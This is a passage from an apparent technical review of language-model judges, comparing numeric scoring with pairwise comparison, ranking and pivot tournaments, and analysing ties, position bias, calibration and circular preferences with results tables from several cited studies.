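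Asking the judge to state its confidence in words or numbers doesn't help much, because a stated confidence can be as coarse as a score. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that their judge almost always reported high confidence. They also tried weighting each vote by the average token probability of the text it came from. With 12 calls, this changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points compared with an unweighted vote, and usually for the worse.

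Probabilities at the score token were more useful. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores for MT-Bench pairs to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, which answer people would prefer. The average squared error, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, was 0.145 when the predictions used the most likely scores and 0.097 when they used expected scores.

But a number between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a calibrated probability. Kwok and colleagues rescale expected scores to between 0 and 1, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between two scores into a preference. Even if one attempt gets the highest possible score and the other the lowest, the formula gives the higher-scoring one only a 73% chance of winning. This limit doesn't affect which attempt ranks higher, but a developer who wants to send uncertain comparisons to a person would first need to check, on labelled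 pairs, how often a "60%" preference is right.

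## Does comparing answers directly work better than scoring them?

Longer scales, averaging and expected scores are all ways to get finer scores from the judge. A developer can instead show the judge two answers together and ask which is better, so that the judge only has to detect a difference.

Comparing answers directly usually produces far fewer ties than scoring them. Whether it also picks better answers depends on the judge, the number of answers and how the developer handles position bias.

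### Seven thousand pairs in two formats

The evidence most favourable to direct comparison comes from Landesberg, who had GPT-5 compare the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs. The answers already had scores from 0 to 100. The prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

| Format | Tie rate | Correct on untied pairs | Tie-aware accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
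| Scores from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The scores had tied 3,662 pairs in which the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of those pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the answers differed little in quality to 94.1% when they differed a lot. By a rough calculation, breaking these ties correctly accounts for about 16 points of the 20-point rise in tie-aware accuracy.

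Both recovery figures equal twice the tie-aware accuracy minus one, so they seem to give every pair the same weight, however much the answers differ in quality. Weighting pairs by that difference would probably raise the figure for direct comparison, which did best on pairs with large differences. But 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the test easier.

A bigger problem is that the two formats may not have used the same judge. Landesberg names GPT-5 for both, but the stored scores seem to come from a weaker model, for the reasons given earlier. If so, some of the improvement comes from a better judge rather than from the format.

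### One judge scoring, ranking and comparing

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* avoids this problem by having the same two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, do all three tasks. They judged 2,046 short descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft, in groups of about seven. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked each group twice with the descriptions presented in a different order each time, and compared some pairs in both orders. The reference was the reward the simulator gave each attempt.

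| Tie-aware accuracy | Scores | Ranking | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

The stronger judge, Flash, was slightly more accurate than the weaker one when ranking but slightly less accurate when scoring. It gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs within a group tied. Ties explain only about half of its 10-point gap between scoring and ranking. On the pairs that its scores separated, Flash was right about 61% of the time, compared with about 66% for its rankings. Seeing the descriptions together apparently improved its judgment as well as breaking ties.

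Ranking was also cheaper. Two rankings of a group took two calls, while scoring took about seven.

The accuracy figures look poor partly because the simulator's reward didn't match the goal in the prompt. The simulator gave no landing bonus to craft that stood still on the pad with their engines firing slightly, a rule the prompt never mentioned. Both judges' rankings were essentially always right when one craft had crashed and the other hadn't, but every format was close to chance when the rewards were nearly equal.

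Comparison has also done better than scoring on tasks with checkable answers. Kwok and colleagues report that an earlier pairwise method solved more problems than selecting by scores: 31.0% against 29.7% on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Lite, 86.0% against 83.3% on the mathematics competition AIME, and 73.3% against 63.5% on another, HMMT. However, the pairwise method had three times the budget. In the JETTS benchmark, round-robin comparisons beat 1–5 ratings on most datasets, but they used nine times as many verdicts.

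### Six comparisons for four answers

Landesberg also ran a stricter test, in which one judge scored four answers to a prompt and then compared all six pairs. Scoring did better than direct comparison in this test.

| Recovery | Scoring, 4 calls | All 6 comparisons | 4 of the 6 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

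The full set of comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many for GPT-5. Landesberg describes the last column as matching scoring's token budget, but it matches only the number of calls. If its four comparisons were as long on average as those in the full set, they would use about 1.6 and 1.4 times as many tokens as scoring. Comparison therefore did worse than scoring even with more tokens.

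The samples are small. If results vary between prompts about as much as in Landesberg's main benchmark, each recovery figure has a standard error of about 8 points with 100 prompts and 13 points with 40. Recovery using GPT-4.1-mini's scores was 43.6% on the 500 prompts described earlier, compared with 26.2% here. The test is better evidence that comparison doesn't guarantee an improvement than that it makes selection worse.

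Two features of the test may have hurt comparison. It used only six calls for six pairs, so each pair was judged in one order and position bias could have affected every verdict. GPT-5's scores were also already good, so comparison could improve little on them.

A larger analysis suggests the opposite. Landesberg ranked four answers to each of 3,741 prompts using the comparisons available from the 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. These prompts had an average of fewer than two comparisons each. Even a perfect judge that compared one random pair per prompt and kept the winner would recover only about 55%, so 51.3% is surprisingly high for such sparse and imperfect verdicts. The way Landesberg chose the pairs may have raised the result. The analysis also uses the same stored scores, so the doubt about the judge's identity applies here too.

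### Small biases that scores conceal

A coarse score hides small biases as well as small differences in quality. Suppose B's true quality is 0.70 and C's is 0.69, but the judge slightly favours longer answers, adding 0.02 for every 20 extra words. C has 80 words and B has 60, so C appears better, at 0.71 to B's 0.70. On a 1–5 scale, both still get a 4 and a random draw picks each half the time, whereas a direct comparison picks C every time.

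The loss here is tiny, but the same thing happens in every close pair, so a model trained on the verdicts would learn to write longer answers. According to Landesberg, *The Comparative Trap* (2025) shows that comparison can amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt.

### Separating position from preference

Position bias exists only when the judge sees several answers at once. A developer can measure it by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose verdicts run from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If the judge prefers an answer by q and leans towards the first position by b, its verdicts are

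v₁ = q + b when that answer comes first

v₂ = −q + b when it comes second.

The preference is therefore q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and the position bias is b = (v₁ + v₂)/2. If the judge rates answer A slightly better (+1) when A comes first and tied (0) when A comes second, then q and b are both 0.5, so the preference for A is as large as the bias toward the first position.

Gondara and colleagues had each judge compare 500 answers, each against the fixed answer to its prompt. They also had each judge compare 4,000 answers with identical copies, where the only correct verdict is a tie.

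| Judge | Position bias b | Correlation of q with the reference gap | Ties on identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards the second answer, while Nemotron leaned strongly towards the first. Nemotron's preferences had almost no relation to quality once the effect of position was removed. Comparing identical answers isn't a sufficient check for position bias, because Qwen declared a tie in nearly all of those comparisons but favoured the second position when the answers differed.

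In the five-format study's tournament, this bias made judges favor certain answers because of their place in the list. Each judge compared every pair once, with the earlier-listed answer always first in the prompt, so the first-listed answer came first in all its comparisons and the last-listed answer came second in all of its comparisons. On prompts with four answers, Nemotron picked the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek picked the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be about 25%, because the list order was almost unrelated to quality.

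These tournaments had the fewest ties of any format but picked worse answers than the 0–100 scores did. Qwen picked a best answer on 53.6% of prompts with the tournament and 61.6% with scores. For Nemotron, the figures were 37.8% and 53.7%, and picking at random would have given 35.7%. Nemotron's tournament had a tie for first place on only 4% of prompts, so a developer who compared formats only by their ties would have chosen the tournament, even though it was barely better than chance.

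Judging each pair in both orders would have prevented this, but it would have taken twice as many judgments. Randomising the order would also have prevented it, with no extra judgments, but would have left the error in each verdict.

### Preferences that go in circles

Apart from ties, scores always rank answers consistently, but comparisons may not. Suppose a judge prefers C to B because C uses an everyday analogy, B to D because B is shorter, and D to C because D avoids the word "wavelength". With only these three answers, each wins once and loses once, so the result is a three-way tie. If a fourth answer, A, beats all three, it wins despite the cycle.

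Ties can return even without a consistent cycle of this kind. If a judge compared four answers in pairs and decided all six comparisons at random, two or three answers would tie for the most wins on half of all prompts. Graded verdicts, such as "much better" and "slightly better", make exact ties rarer but don't make the order more reliable.

Xu and colleagues measured how often such inconsistencies occur in the three-model comparisons described earlier, which used AlpacaEval's instructions. They counted a preference as a tie if it averaged between 0.475 and 0.525 over the two orders.

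| Inconsistent instructions | Near-ties count as ties | No tie threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, three clearly different models | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three similar models | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, all four sets of models | 21–23% | 0.2–2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies in the middle column involve ties, not cycles. The count includes cases where the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. Those verdicts can be reasonable. For example, a judge that detects only differences above 0.03 should give them when A, B and C have qualities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86.

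Nearly all the real cycles involved position bias. For the three similar models, 23 of about 800 instructions had an inconsistency without the threshold. In 22 of those, at least one of the three preferences changed with the order of the answers. The remaining case was the only inconsistency among the 217 instructions where all three preferences held in both orders. Xu and colleagues argue that judges also have inherently circular preferences, perhaps because they apply different criteria to different pairs, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

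When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned before judging, its preferences depended less on answer position, but the number of instructions with inconsistent verdicts rose from 23 to 47. It rose to 92 when the judge could also declare ties. Part of this increase probably comes from exact ties, which count as inconsistent when they conflict with the other verdicts.

Averaging removes most cycles between whole models. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged results over both answer orders and all instructions. When they used one random order per comparison, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

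### A cheaper tournament

Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

A knockout tournament among n answers needs only n − 1 comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. With 16 answers, the best one must win four times in a row. If the judge is right 80% of the time, it wins the tournament on 41% of prompts.

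Kwok and colleagues use a pivot tournament, which compares the leading answers more often than the others. Suppose there are six explanations of why the sky is blue: the usual A, B, C and D, plus E, which wrongly says that the sky reflects the sea, and F, which is correct but too technical for a child.

1. The system arranges the answers in a random ring, for example A, C, E, B, F, D and back to A. The judge compares each answer with its two neighbours. Each answer comes first once and second once, which balances position bias in this round.
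2. Suppose A beats C and D, B beats E and F, C beats E, and D beats F. A and B have won both of their comparisons, so they become the pivots.
3. The judge compares the pivots with each other and with every answer they haven't met. That adds five comparisons: A with B, E and F, and B with C and D.
4. Suppose A wins all three of its new comparisons, while B beats D but loses to C. The system divides each answer's wins by its number of comparisons. A has 5 out of 5, C has 2 out of 3 and B has 3 out of 5, so the system returns A.

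This took 11 comparisons instead of 15. Dividing by the number of comparisons matters because pivots are compared more often. In Kwok and colleagues' version, the judge gives each answer an expected score, and the difference determines what fraction of a win each receives, so a narrow win counts for little more than a narrow loss.

The tournament avoids more comparisons as the number of answers grows. With 20 answers and one pivot, it needs 37 instead of 190. Kwok and colleagues tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench, with 20 attempts at each of 89 tasks.

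| Method | Comparisons in total | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 52.6% |
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Using one pivot gave 89% of the full round-robin's gain over a random pick, with 20% of the comparisons. The remaining gap of 1.6 points amounts to one or two tasks, so the extra comparisons may not have helped.

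The second round may still contain position bias. When the published algorithm pairs a pivot with another answer, it lists the pivot second, and it doesn't mention swapping them. A judge like Nemotron would favour the other answers over the pivots if it saw them in that order. A developer can avoid this by randomising the order.

A similar shortcut works for ranking models. Xu and colleagues compare a new model with one random opponent, estimate its strength, and then repeatedly match it with the opponent closest in estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 matches instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with Arena's human votes almost as well as those from a full round-robin.

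### When a tie is the right verdict

A forced choice between equally good answers does no harm in best-of-n selection, but in a report or a training set it looks the same as a real preference.

Judges often pick a winner when they should declare a tie. Of Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, about 520 were tied on both the scores and the reference labels. Direct comparison declared only about 270 ties across all the pairs, and in about 80 of those the labels favoured one answer. That leaves at most about 190 ties among the 520 pairs, so direct comparison picked a winner in at least 60% of them. The prompt discouraged ties, so this doesn't show that the judge couldn't recognise them.

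Judges may underuse a neutral verdict even when the prompt encourages it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had judges fact-check claims by labelling them as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. On 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting", four judges chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time, even though the prompt forbade this and demonstrated the right label three times. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had mislabelled this way. Asking separately whether two answers are equally good might also catch missed ties, but mixed evidence is only loosely analogous to equal quality.

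Ties created by order-swapping can hide clear differences. Yu and colleagues had their four small models choose the more relevant of two passages in both orders, and counted contradictory choices as ties. Human assessors had given the two passages in each pair different grades, so none of the ties was correct by their labels. The models tied on 30% to 45% of pairs. (The paper gives 24% for one model, but its other percentages for that model imply 30%.) Even when one passage was among the most relevant and the other was irrelevant, they tied nearly a third of the time. When a model made the same choice in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

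The probability of the chosen token doesn't show which choices will change when the answers are swapped. In about 75% of the contradictory pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders. Landesberg found similar overconfidence in 490 comparisons. When the token probability for the first answer averaged 98%, that answer was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state the probability as a number reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12, but the stated probabilities were still unreliable in the middle of the range. Answers with a stated probability of about 69% were better only 46% of the time.

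Random mistakes on nearly equal pairs may do little harm in training. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* used comparisons to train models to land the simulated spacecraft. With correct comparisons, the average final score was 262. When about a quarter of the comparisons were deliberately wrong, the average fell to 70 if the errors were equally likely on every pair, but only to 258 if they were concentrated on near-ties and to 250 if they depended on position. A wrong verdict on a near-tie rewards an attempt that is almost as good as the other, and position errors tend to cancel out if the order is unrelated to quality.

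Near-ties do more harm when there are few clear pairs to learn from. In a second experiment, the craft had to land on the left half of the pad, and Flash-Lite compared the attempts. Early in training, nearly every attempt crashed, and Flash-Lite was right on only 53% of pairs of similar crashes. The trained models finished on the left in 99% of the attempts that didn't crash, but they landed in only 27% of all attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective.
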